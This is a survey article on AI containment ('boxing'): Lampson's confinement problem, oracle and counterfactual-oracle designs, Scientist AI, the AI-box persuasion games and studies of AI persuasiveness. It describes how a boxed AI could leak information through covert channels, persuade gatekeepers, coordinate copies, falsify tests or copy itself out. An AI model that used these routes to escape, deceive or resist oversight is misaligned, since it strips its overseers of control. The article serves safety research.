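# AI boxing and containment: the proposals and what became of them

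## What it means to contain an AI

AI containment means putting barriers around an AI system so that it cannot affect the outside world, or communicate with it, without authorization. It is also called AI boxing or AI confinement, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) uses the three terms interchangeably. A barrier may be physical, such as the lack of any network connection. It may also be software that limits which files a program can reach, or a rule about who may talk to the system and how long its answers may be. The idea comes from computer security in the early 1970s, when people worried about what someone else's program might do with their data.

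### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) set out the original version of the problem in three pages. Butler Lampson worked at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, at a time when many users' programs shared one computer. He imagined a customer giving data to a service, meaning a program that somebody else wrote and owns. A service that calculates income tax, for example, has to read the customer's figures, and the customer needs a way to stop it from passing them to its owner. The service could also harm the customer by doing its job badly, but that would leave wrong outputs as evidence, whereas a leak usually leaves no trace.

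Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three kinds of channel. One kind, the legitimate channel, has to exist and carries information by design. For example, the tax program's owner must see a copy of the bill, so the program can pad the bill until its last digits encode the customer's income.

A storage channel is any place where the service can leave something for an outsider to read, immediately or later. A crude example is a temporary file that the tax program puts in a shared folder for its owner to find. Lampson also gave a case in which the service writes nothing. Many systems prevent one program from writing to a file while another is reading it. The service either opens a file for reading or leaves it closed, and the owner's program tries to open the same file for writing. The owner learns one bit from whether the attempt succeeds. With two more files to signal "bit sent" and "bit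 received", the two programs can pass a message of any length.

A covert channel is a path that can carry information though nobody meant it to. The tax program computes hard for a second and then idles for a second, and another program run by the owner on the same machine detects the slowdown. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, a set of university lecture slides, lists power consumption as another covert channel, and uses the term timing channel when the timing of events carries the message. Yampolskiy, in *The AI containment problem*, suggests that an AI with control of its processor's cooling fan could use the fan to send Morse code.

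Such leaks can be measured in bits. A bill that may take any of 1,024 amounts carries at most ten bits, since 2^10 = 1,024, and twelve monthly bills carry at most 120. Noise from other programs slows a covert channel but does not close it. As long as the service has any effect on the machine, a suitable encoding will get the message through.

Lampson's simplest solution was total isolation, in which the confined program calls no other program. He thought it impractical, because even an innocent-looking request to the operating system can leak information. He preferred masking, a rule that the customer must determine everything that goes into the legitimate and covert channels. The customer calculates the bill from published prices, and the service can accept it or refuse the job. The operating system then holds the program to the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing it down or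 generating pointless disk traffic. That can be inefficient, so a customer who can tolerate some leakage may cap the channel's capacity instead, which is less wasteful. Masking also depends on a complete list of channels, and Lampson doubted that anyone could compile one rigorously for a system of even moderate complexity.

### When the program may want to get out

In Lampson's example, the service's owner plants the leak in the program and collects the leaked data. An ordinary program has no reason of its own to leak anything, but AI containment deals with a program that might. It could escape without an accomplice by persuading a person or exploiting a security hole, so containment has to protect everything the system could reach if it got loose.

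Babcock and colleagues rely on the "basic AI drives" thesis, which holds that an advanced AI with almost any goal will tend to develop the subgoals of preserving itself, improving itself and acquiring resources. They infer that an unsafe system would probably try to falsify its tests, plant dormant copies of itself in device firmware (the software built into hardware) and break into computers on the internet.

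*A Cyber Science Based Ontology for Artificial General Intelligence Containment* (2018) objects that this literature presupposes a binary world, with the AI on one side and everything else on the other, and a zero-sum outcome. That description seems fair. Babcock and colleagues had partly conceded the point a year earlier, when they wrote that the drives thesis, even if false, may still serve as an upper bound on the difficulty of the problem. Security engineers often reason this way, since they can design good defenses without a theory of the attacker. The weakness of this approach is that barriers built for the worst case make a system harder to work with. Babcock and colleagues themselves worry that a researcher might break something security-critical to get around a limitation.

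A program that can reason about its own leaks also upsets Lampson's fallback of capping capacity. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, points out that a cap limits how many bits get out, which is different from limiting how much harm they do. There is no reason to expect an ordinary program to leak the worst part of a record first. A strategic one can spend a single bit on the fact that matters most, say whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. On his account a cap supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of these holds:

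- the sender does not reason strategically;
- sender and receiver have too little in common to settle, without discussion, on which fact the bit refers to;
- the remaining capacity is too small for even that one fact.

Schroeder de Witt thinks finding and closing every channel is no more promising, because nobody can completely specify what a learned program will do. His argument is conceptual, and he says some of his evidence that language models can set up such signals is preliminary. The argument also requires a receiver who knows what the bit means, and a researcher reading test results ordinarily doesn't. Still, showing that only a few bits get out is no longer enough by itself to argue that a system is safe.

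People who propose running such a system in a box anyway want to test it, study it, or use its answers. Babcock and colleagues put testing first. They say containment is "not a long-term solution for AI safety" and want to use it to try out designs with stronger safety properties, because developers are very unlikely to get those properties right at the first attempt. Study is broader and includes designs that may not share human values and that nobody intends to release. Using the answers is the hardest purpose to contain, because a useful answer has to reach the people who asked for it, while a test could in principle report a single bit, pass or fail.

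Containment is a form of capability control, which limits what an AI can do, whereas motivational control shapes what it is disposed to do. The sturdier properties that Babcock and colleagues hope for are motivational. One is value learning, in which the system learns what humans value and furthers it. The other is corrigibility, in which the system helps its developers find and fix its faults, or at least does not resist them. They write that a system with both would not need containing. But finding out whether a system has them takes a test it cannot tamper with, so even someone who hopes to rely entirely on motivational control needs some capability control to check the result.

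### The literature from 1986 to 2017

The argument over whether confinement could work began long before there was much to confine.

- 1986: Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his writing on nanotechnology, argued (in Vernor Vinge's later summary) that people could confine superhuman machines and safely examine and use their results.
- 1993: Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, replied that confinement is impractical by its nature, because a fast enough mind would come up with advice that happened to set it free.
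- 2002: Eliezer Yudkowsky described his AI-box experiment, in which one person plays a boxed AI and tries to talk a gatekeeper, the person with the power to release it, into doing so.
- 2010: The philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof singularity", an ideal in which AI develops inside a virtual world and nothing leaks out.
- 2012: Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, analyzed ways of controlling an oracle, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.
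- 2012: Yampolskiy, in *Leakproofing the singularity*, took up Chalmers's problem, defined an "Artificial Intelligence Confinement Problem" and proposed a protocol for more secure confinement.
- 2016: Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy presented *The AGI Containment Problem* at a conference in New York, on what a container for testing artificial general intelligence (AI at roughly human level across most cognitive tasks) would have to do.
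- 2017: The same three authors expanded that paper into their guidelines, with the aim of helping researchers to build such a container.

### What there is to contain in a deep-learning system

Most of these authors wrote without a particular machine in mind. The systems that laboratories now run come from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. A box can enclose the parts of such a system separately.

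Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are stored in a file. A network with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The file does nothing until a computer loads and runs it, and many computers can run the same file at once, each for a separate conversation or task. A language model produces text, and it can do more than write only if a surrounding program reads that text and carries out the commands in it, using tools such as a web browser, a file editor or an email account.

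Lampson assumed that a confined program must be memoryless, unable to carry anything over from one call to the next. A running copy of a model comes close to that, since answering a question ordinarily leaves the weights unchanged. Developers then restore memory by letting the model save notes to disk or by training its successor on old transcripts. Both amount to storage channels in Lampson's sense.

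With this anatomy in hand, "the AI got out" turns out to be ambiguous between three events.

A copy of the weights can get out if a thief, an insider or conceivably a running copy of the model with access to the file sends it to a computer elsewhere. Whoever holds the file can then run the model without any of the original barriers, and switching off the laboratory's servers won't stop it. The defender's main advantage is the size of the file. Sending 140 gigabytes through a covert channel of 100 bits per second would take about 355 years, so limiting channel capacity is a useful defense here.

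An AI can affect outside systems while its weights stay where they are. For example, a running copy with a network connection and a tool for executing commands can change files on a stranger's computer. Shutting that copy down stops its activity but does not undo the effects. These actions have to be limited through permissions on the tools and the network, since protecting the weights file does not prevent them.

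Information or influence can also get out through the outputs. A person may believe an answer and act on it, or a programmer may paste the model's code into a product. The answer is a legitimate channel, like the bill, and closing it defeats the purpose of asking. Limiting the channel's capacity helps much less than it does with the weights, because a few words of bad advice may be enough.

These distinctions mattered less in the early literature, which mostly described one AI on one machine. Vinge compared the AI to a single person locked in their own house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Yampolskiy describes the common theme of the field as keeping a superintelligent agent "in a sealed hardware". Schroeder de Witt remarks that Yampolskiy's 2012 work restricts a single agent's capabilities and information flows, and leaves out confined parties that have to coordinate. Babcock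 and colleagues come closest to present practice, since they want a container to support computation spread over several machines. But the only copies of the AI in their threat model are ones it makes as part of an escape.

Laboratories themselves now routinely make copies of a model and may set them to work together. A model can escape and still be in the laboratory, because stealing its weights leaves the original file on the laboratory's disk. One running copy can also misuse its tools while the others behave as they should. Copies of the same model share the same training, which presumably makes it easier for them to agree on what a one-bit signal means. If so, boxing each copy separately gives limited assurance about what the copies could do together.

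## An AI that only answers questions

An oracle is an AI that answers questions and is allowed no other effect on the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a forum that hosted much of this debate. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* compares the oracle with two other kinds of system, which Grace (2014) summarizes for a reading group in *Superintelligence 15*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts by itself in pursuit of goals that may reach far into the future. For malaria, an oracle could describe a vaccine, a genie could manufacture it when told to, and a sovereign might start work on the disease without any instruction.

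These systems differ less in ability than in what people let them do. Bostrom thinks that each kind could more or less imitate the others, and that anyone who can build a good oracle can probably build a generally capable AI. Turning an oracle into a genie may therefore take little more than connecting its answers to a machine that carries them out.

### The 2012 design and the case for it

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, in *Thinking inside the box*, leave open how the oracle would think, but they assume that it runs on a single physical substrate, so there is one place to guard, and that its operators can easily shut it off and restart it. They also assume that its background knowledge sits in a separate, read-only store that the operators can detach. Because the store is read-only, the oracle cannot leave notes there for a later run.

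The argument that an AI that only answers questions is safer than an unconfined one begins with its lack of robot arms or a factory. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a shorter companion to the 2012 paper, counts this as a definite achievement, because a superintelligence with a manufacturing base would have countless ways to break out. But it also objects that an AI that talks to people may get them to act physically on its behalf.

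The next premise is that the oracle affects the world only through its answers. Even if that is true, those answers may have large effects. The companion paper warns that they could push human development in a particular direction. Even if every answer were true, an economy could also come to depend on an oracle so heavily that nobody dares to switch it off.

Finally, people can judge an answer before they act on it. This works well for some questions, such as the factors of a large number, which anyone with a computer can check by multiplying them. It works badly for a new technology, in which a superintelligence would probably be able to hide a "poison pill" from its users, according to the companion paper.

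The companion paper concludes that an oracle is safer than an autonomous AI, but not that it is safe. It also argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify. Libertarians and communists would build different values into an autonomous AI, but they would agree that a safe oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately. Because human values take a very long description, the paper argues, a safe autonomous AI would be many orders of magnitude harder to specify. A taxonomy by Luke Muehlhauser, summarized on LessWrong, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On that view, a goal-directed oracle can affect the world deeply through its answers alone, so it is safe only if its goals are fully compatible with human ones.

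The companion paper's argument seems overstated. Accuracy alone does not determine which of several true answers an oracle should give or what it should leave out, and the libertarians and communists might well disagree about that. An oracle's designers could still manage with a much shorter list of values than a sovereign's designers would need.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Grace quotes, objects that even an AI that only answers questions would have goals. To produce a superintelligent answer, he argues, a system has to choose what to look up, which lines of thought to follow and which of countless possible sentences to output. He counts all of this as optimization, which gives the system goals even if nobody gave it any. More computing power would serve the goal of having correct beliefs, so in the extreme case the oracle would convert everything outside its box into computers. The argument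 depends on the step from selecting good answers to seeking resources for better ones. A pocket calculator, which Bostrom gives as an example of a narrow superintelligent oracle, selects good answers without seeking resources. The main dispute is whether a general system can do the same, and later designs try to ensure that it can.

### Which questions to ask, and when to reset

The 2012 paper distinguishes between asking an oracle for predictions and asking it to solve problems. A prediction is a forecast of what will happen, perhaps on the assumption that a government adopts a certain policy. The people asking supply the options and can later check the answer against what happens. To solve a problem, the oracle has to find something, such as a cure or a plan. It searches a huge space of solutions, some of which will satisfy the wording of the request in a way that nobody wanted.

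For the same reason, the paper favors answers that people can check and actions that they can reverse. The companion paper suggests a way to check large numbers of answers. Operators ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, collect the answers, and thoroughly check a random sample. They have to choose the sample after collecting the answers, since an oracle that can recognize a test question may answer it differently. If 1,000 sampled answers all prove correct, the operators can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all the answers are wrong.

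Checking a random sample of answers gives a good estimate of how often the oracle errs, but reveals little about how bad its worst error is. If one answer in 10,000 is a deliberate trap, a random check of 1,000 has a 90% chance of missing it. A missed trap is less dangerous when people can reverse what they did on the oracle's advice, which is possible with a bad bus timetable but not with an engineered organism that has begun to spread.

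The philosopher Toby Ord proposed resetting the oracle after each answer. The operators would erase its working memory and restart it from its original state, so it would have no record of earlier questions. It could not study one questioner's weaknesses over several weeks, or remember which part of a hidden message it had already sent. The companion paper says that resets prevent certain kinds of long-term plan, and ranks them above nested virtual machines and limits on the oracle's input.

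A reset does not erase the memories of the people outside, who may paste an earlier answer into their next question. It also does not protect them from a single answer that does all its damage after the system has shut down. The online discussion *problems with counterfactual oracles* adds that a clever enough agent would expect a nearly identical copy of itself to face a similar question later. If it cares how that copy fares, it still has a reason to escape. A reset therefore works best on a system that cares only about the present answer, and erasing a system's memory does not make it care only about that.

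### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

Even a prediction can be risky, because people react to it. If everyone trusts an oracle and it predicts a company's collapse, investors sell, customers leave and the company collapses. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has an incentive to choose self-fulfilling predictions.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes a counterfactual oracle to remove this incentive. The paper assumes the worst case, in which at least one possible answer would eventually lead people to release the system, and release would bring it the maximum reward.

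1. The operators ask about some quantity F that a machine can measure later, such as a company's profit. The oracle gives an answer, o.
2. With a small probability, an "erasure" occurs, which means that no person will ever see this answer.
3. If there is no erasure, the system shuts down with a reward of zero. Only then do the operators read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, an automated system waits for the true value of F and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

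The reward is therefore I × S(F, o), where I equals 1 if the answer o is erased unread and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when the answer equals the expected value of F, such as minus the squared error, −(F − o)². The best answer is the expected value of F in a world where nobody has read the answer. The AI gains nothing by writing a message to persuade the operators to open the box, because the reward is already fixed at zero if they read it, and the message is scored as a bad prediction if they don't.

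Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network and 26 fictional companies. Suppose one company would make a profit of 6 if the public saw no forecast. If the public does see one, the profit becomes 70% of 6 plus 60% of the forecast.

- The counterfactual oracle answers 6. When people read this, the actual profit is 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8, so the forecast is off by 1.8.
- An oracle that earned its reward for accuracy on published forecasts could answer 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. It would be exactly right, having raised the profit by 4.5 to make itself right.

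In the experiment the network's error fell to zero in the erased episodes and stayed above zero in the others. That remaining error is one drawback, since users get a forecast for a world slightly different from their own.

Sometimes people want a forecast of what will happen if nobody hears it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes for self-defeating prophecies. For example, a counterfactual oracle would describe the flood that would come if nobody heard the warning, and a city could then build a flood wall.

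Other drawbacks are harder to avoid. A machine must be able to grade the answer, so a question about a medical treatment is useful only if somebody tests the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. If erasures happen once in 100 questions, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 graded answers, and people never see those 1,000. Operators also mustn't respond to an erasure by putting the same question to a second oracle, because the first might anticipate this and predict a world in which people have read the second one's answer.

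Armstrong later offered prizes for good questions. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* he reported that the best entries for this design asked the oracle what people would have achieved by doing some difficult work themselves. That could save years of research, but people still have to do the work in the erased cases so that the oracle's answer can be graded.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) models this design as a causal graph and finds that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world, because that world no longer affects its reward. This result concerns only the reward, and a trained network may end up pursuing something else. Wei Dai raises this objection among others in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), and thinks it misleading to call the design safe. A commenter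 there adds that the grading machine is a physical system that the oracle might tamper with. The design usefully removes one clear reason to manipulate people, but it still needs a secure box and some assurance about what the training produced.

### From chatbots to agents

Language models reached the public as something close to oracles, more because of product design than containment. At its release in November 2022, OpenAI's ChatGPT took in text and replied with text. It could not open a web page or run a program, and nothing carried over from one conversation to the next.

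Parts of the 2012 design were missing even then. The model's knowledge and reasoning ability are stored in the same weights, so there is no separate knowledge store to detach. Many copies of the model also ran on many machines. Over the next few years, OpenAI lifted most of the remaining restrictions. In March 2023 it announced plugins that let ChatGPT browse the web and run code, and in February 2024 it began testing memory across conversations. In January 2025 it released Operator, an agent that clicks and types in its own web browser.

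Other companies went the same way. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) described the leading AI companies as increasingly focused on generalist agents, systems that plan, act and pursue goals across almost every task people can do. A tool that runs commands is a manipulator in the sense of the 2012 argument, because it lets an agent affect the world by means other than its answers. Human judgment is also a weaker safeguard, because an agent on a long task may take hundreds of steps between human checks.

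*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight as one force pushing AI toward autonomy. It adds that a language model answering questions in a persistent world is already an agent, though its actions are text and it has less bandwidth than most agents. This fits the old objection that an AI's answers affect the world. Still, if a model can only recommend deleting a file, someone has the chance to refuse, which they may not have if the model can use a command line.

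Ord's reset survives in a weaker form. Ord would reset the system after every answer. A chatbot usually starts each new session blank, but it retains the whole conversation until the session ends, and an agent's session can last for hours. Any notes the model has saved carry over to the next session, which undoes part of the reset. Users can get close to Ord's version by asking one question per session with memory and tools switched off, but many of the most valuable tasks are impossible that way.

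### The oracle's return as "Scientist AI"

In the same 2025 paper that described the turn to agents, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his coauthors proposed an alternative called Scientist AI. One part of the system is a world model that generates theories to explain data, and the other uses those theories to infer answers to questions, giving a probability for each answer. They want scientists to use it in research, including research on building smarter AI safely. They also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the risk of harm from an agent's proposed action and blocks the action if that risk is too high.

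The Scientist AI proposal borrows from the older designs. Like the counterfactual oracle, the AI can make its predictions for an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no effect. The proposal also rules out persistent recurrence, in which the results of one run feed into later ones, a restriction that resembles Ord's reset.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) contrast their approach with earlier work on oracles, which tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They propose to "train the AI within the box" so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences.

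Their Predictor learns from text that a preliminary step has relabeled. A newspaper's claim that a bridge is safe becomes a record that the newspaper made this claim on a certain date, and whether the bridge is safe is a separate question. Similarly, a person's stated goal becomes evidence to explain rather than an example to imitate. The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that a prediction's effects after its release never influence the training. This partly answers Yudkowsky, because although training still selects strongly among possible networks, it selects for agreement with a fixed body of evidence and so never directly rewards a network for changing the world.

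Code around the Predictor decides whether to release each answer by comparing the odds of some specified harm if the answer goes out with the odds if the system stays silent. Suppose the chance of harm is 1 in 1,000 without the answer and 1 in 100 with it. Releasing the answer raises the odds about tenfold, which is 2.3 on the paper's logarithmic scale. If the operators have set their threshold below 2.3, the system withholds the answer.

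The paper proves that, under its assumptions, training has only a small probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. To do harm on purpose, a Predictor would have to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. The paper argues that such patterns are rare among possible networks and that nothing in the training favors them. The result depends heavily on this rarity, which is an assumption. The paper gives requirements for the relabeling step but no finished algorithm, and its guarantee does not cover honest mistakes or human misuse.

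The guardrail has also drawn criticism. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) presents theorems implying that a filter cannot reliably block every harmful prompt to an AI more powerful than itself, and that even a stronger checker may miss some dangerous outputs. The paper also questions why anyone would run an untrusted agent if a trustworthy Scientist AI had similar abilities at a similar cost.

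The theorems don't rule out a guardrail that catches most attacks. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one component that needs other, partly independent controls around it. The question about cost is harder to answer. Bengio and his coauthors answer that society may build agents despite the risks and will then need something trustworthy to check them. That is plausible given what companies have done since 2022, but accepting it means giving up the hope that an oracle would make agents unnecessary.

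Developers have thus stopped limiting their main products to answering questions, and have kept the fresh start only where memory and long tasks don't override it. Researchers have revived the oracle, but now focus on how to train it. So far the evidence for the 2026 version is a proof and a list of requirements, and the paper notes that its guarantees do not stop anyone from using the Predictor as part of an agent.

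## Whether people can be trusted to keep the box shut

A box with a human gatekeeper is secure only if the gatekeeper can refuse to let the AI out. Many early advocates of boxing thought refusing would be easy, since text on a screen can't force anyone to do anything. In 2002 Yudkowsky began testing this belief with his AI-box experiment.

### The AI-box games

One player acts as the AI and the other as the gatekeeper, and they type to each other in a private channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may decide beforehand never to open the box. If the box is still shut at the end, the AI player pays a small sum. The first two games had no agreed rules beyond secrecy and the minimum time, and Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules afterwards.

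Under these rules the AI player may lie, plead and threaten within the story, but can't offer real money or make real threats. The gatekeeper may argue back or just say no every time, but has to keep talking until the time is up. A gatekeeper who asks for a week to think is told in a line of text that a week has passed. The AI player also decides how any test turns out, so if the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can supply one that works in the story. To win, the AI player has to get the gatekeeper to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. Tricking the gatekeeper into giving the AI limited internet access doesn't count, although a real AI could probably escape that way.

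Neither player may reveal what went on without the other's consent. Yudkowsky (2002) explained on a mailing list that people who read a transcript would decide that they wouldn't have fallen for that argument. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the games tested what they were meant to test.

Yudkowsky won his first two games as the AI, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20. In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he reported three more. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk his way out, so these gatekeepers had more to lose by opening the box. He won the first of the three and lost the next two, which brought his record to three wins in five games. He stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game later said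 that he had intended to be indifferent to the money, and that he still favored boxing.

Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times, according to *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a wiki page on the AI Alignment Forum. He set no time limit and approached his gatekeepers himself, whereas Yudkowsky's had come to him. The page reports that Corwin and Yudkowsky each got out many times but not every time, and it doesn't give Corwin's score.

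Tuxedage got out of the box in one of his four attempts as the AI. His post *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* reports two wins, but in one of those games he was the gatekeeper and won by keeping the box shut. He had lost once as the AI before then, and he lost twice more later in 2013. SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who released him, said after some thought that he no longer stood by the decision, and compared it to a phase that the conversation had induced. Even a brief change of mind is enough to release an AI if the gatekeeper can open the box immediately.

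Other players have reported mixed results. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another release, while *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* describes a failure against a gatekeeper who found the game uninteresting. Tuxedage thought gatekeepers should win by default and called the exceptions a statistical anomaly.

### What a release proves

In his 2012 paper on leakproofing, Yampolskiy called Yudkowsky's experiments unscientific and said their protocol was explicitly designed to show that confinement is impossible. The rules do favor the AI in ways that a laboratory could change. One gatekeeper alone decides whether to open the box, and he may not consult anyone. A reader of the "generally frustrating" account said he would respond to a real AI by sleeping on its argument and checking it with some other smart people.

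The choice of players is another weakness. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who advocated boxing and said they couldn't imagine how an AI would persuade them. Hal Finney (2002), writing on the same mailing list, wondered whether the first gatekeepers had really been that committed. He suggested that third parties question each gatekeeper in public before the game to show how firm the commitment was. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

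Yudkowsky replied to critics that he was testing a narrower claim. People kept telling him that nothing an AI could say would convince them to let it out, and he wrote that the point of the game was to show that they were wrong. One success is enough for that. If someone who says "I would never let it out" then lets it out, other people have less reason to trust the same feeling in themselves. Strictly, the result refutes only that player's prediction, but it does show that failing to imagine a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists.

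The games establish little more than that some people will release a human role-player after a few hours of typing. They can't show how often a gatekeeper would fail. Yudkowsky and Tuxedage together got out in four of nine games, and even if those nine gatekeepers were a random sample, the true rate could lie anywhere between about 14% and 79%. The rate for a real AI could also be higher or lower than in the game. People may open an imaginary box more readily than a real one because doing so endangers nobody. But the AI player is an ordinary human with an afternoon to try, while a real system could have months and many guards.

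### Precautions for the people at the gate

Between them, the containment papers of 2012 to 2017 recommended several ways to reduce the risk:

- Avoid long, open-ended conversations. Tuxedage kept one tactic in reserve that depended on first drawing the gatekeeper deep into the story, which takes time. Yampolskiy's safe questions, whose answers are very short and constrained, take this precaution furthest.
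- Use several gatekeepers, so that the AI has to persuade more than one person.
- Screen and train the staff who have contact with it.
- Censor alarm messages. A guard who investigates an alarm may otherwise read text that the AI wrote for that guard, and the alarm becomes another way to talk to people.
- Give no single person the power to release the AI.

If a guard has a 1% chance of giving in during any one conversation, the chance of at least one release over 100 conversations is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. If two guards must both agree, and each errs independently, the chance per conversation drops to 1 in 10,000 and the chance over 100 conversations to about 1%. Real guards are unlikely to be that independent. They have had the same training and may find the same argument convincing, and the first to be persuaded may help persuade the other.

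Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers but left other people to run them, so much of the case for this precaution rests on analogy. In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread that Byzantine Laser started, Arenamontanus passed on a colleague's example. Many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way, because jails check guards' decisions and punish disloyal guards. Byzantine Laser proposed a similar arrangement for AI, in which people who have little or no contact with the system control the computers and their outside links.

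Arenamontanus pointed out that this separation doesn't stop the AI from getting someone to act on its advice, because that person doesn't need the keys. Arenamontanus suggested sending the answers to someone other than the person who asked the questions, which at least involves a second person.

### How persuasive real models are

Far better evidence on persuasion now exists, although none of it comes from people guarding a box. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems.

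In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the position again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral. Each shift in the table is the average change in agreement compared with that control group.

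| Human persuaders | Number | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 debaters returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they could practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. The AI's lead, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

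The gap closed when the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed. It normally wrote 294 words per message in under a second, whereas the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under these limits, the AI did exactly as well as the coached debaters and made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people were largely unable to tell when their partner was making things up.

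This supports the old advice against long conversations, but an AI that writes short messages slowly is still about as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, people gave about 21 pence more after talking to the AI and about 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser.

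These effects faded. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

Another limit comes from a 2026 preprint by some of the same researchers, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*. As Hackenburg and colleagues summarize it, a conversation's effects on attitudes and on behavior can be uncorrelated, and conversations packed with information are less effective at getting people to act. For the donation experiment, they therefore instead had the AI explain concretely what a gift would achieve. The method that works best on opinions may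 not work best on a guard.

### From a donation to a broken rule

A donor who gives away 20 pence does something permitted and mildly admirable, at almost no cost. A guard who opens a box breaks a rule he agreed to keep, risks his job and may endanger other people. He has also been warned, and he knows he is talking to an AI that may have an interest in getting out. Knowing this ought to help him resist, though Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

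Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes in his newsletter an experiment that comes somewhat closer to the guard's position. Quiz takers earned a bonus for accuracy, while language models and humans, who could also earn a bonus, tried to steer them toward right or wrong answers. The quiz takers had a reason to resist bad advice, but the language models were still more persuasive than the humans. The comparison is limited because a quiz taker who answers wrongly has made a mistake, while a guard who opens the box may know that he is breaking a rule.

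An average shift in opinion is also a poor guide to a yes-or-no decision. A 13-point rise in agreement from 45 to 58 means someone has changed sides, but a guard whose willingness to open the box rises from 2 to 15 still refuses. Some people may move much further than the average. Of the participants who at first opposed the position they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of humans. Many people presumably had no firm commitment on these policy questions, so the 48% figure is not an estimate of how many guards would give in.

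If persuasion wears off, a compulsory delay between the conversation and the decision should protect the box, but the follow-up took place months later and doesn't show whether waiting overnight would help. Time could also help the AI, because a guard may talk to the same system every day for a year, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. It is sensible for designers of a container to assume that the AI argues at least as well as the best available human. No one knows how often such an AI would get a trained guard to break a serious rule, though agents did put pressure on real people during some tests in 2026.

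Developers have largely abandoned the advice to restrict conversation. Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, and no one screens or trains them first. Ordinary users have no access to the weights, so persuading one doesn't release the model in the way early authors feared. But any of these users could still carry out a model's instructions.

The rule against a lone gatekeeper survives in controls on access to model weights. OpenAI's June 2024 description of its research infrastructure says access to storage containing model weights requires approval from more than one party. Anthropic listed two-party authorization for access to weights among the security controls it announced in May 2025, when it adopted stricter protections for Claude Opus 4. These are the companies' own accounts, and both present the rule mainly as a defense against theft. It would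 also stop an AI from getting its weights out by persuading a single employee to copy them.

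## Limiting what a contained AI can say

One way to keep an AI from talking its guards into releasing it is to let it say very little. The extreme case is Chalmers's "leakproof singularity" of 2010, in which nothing the AI does reaches anyone outside. "Singularity" here means a runaway process in which AIs design ever more intelligent AIs.

### A sealed virtual world

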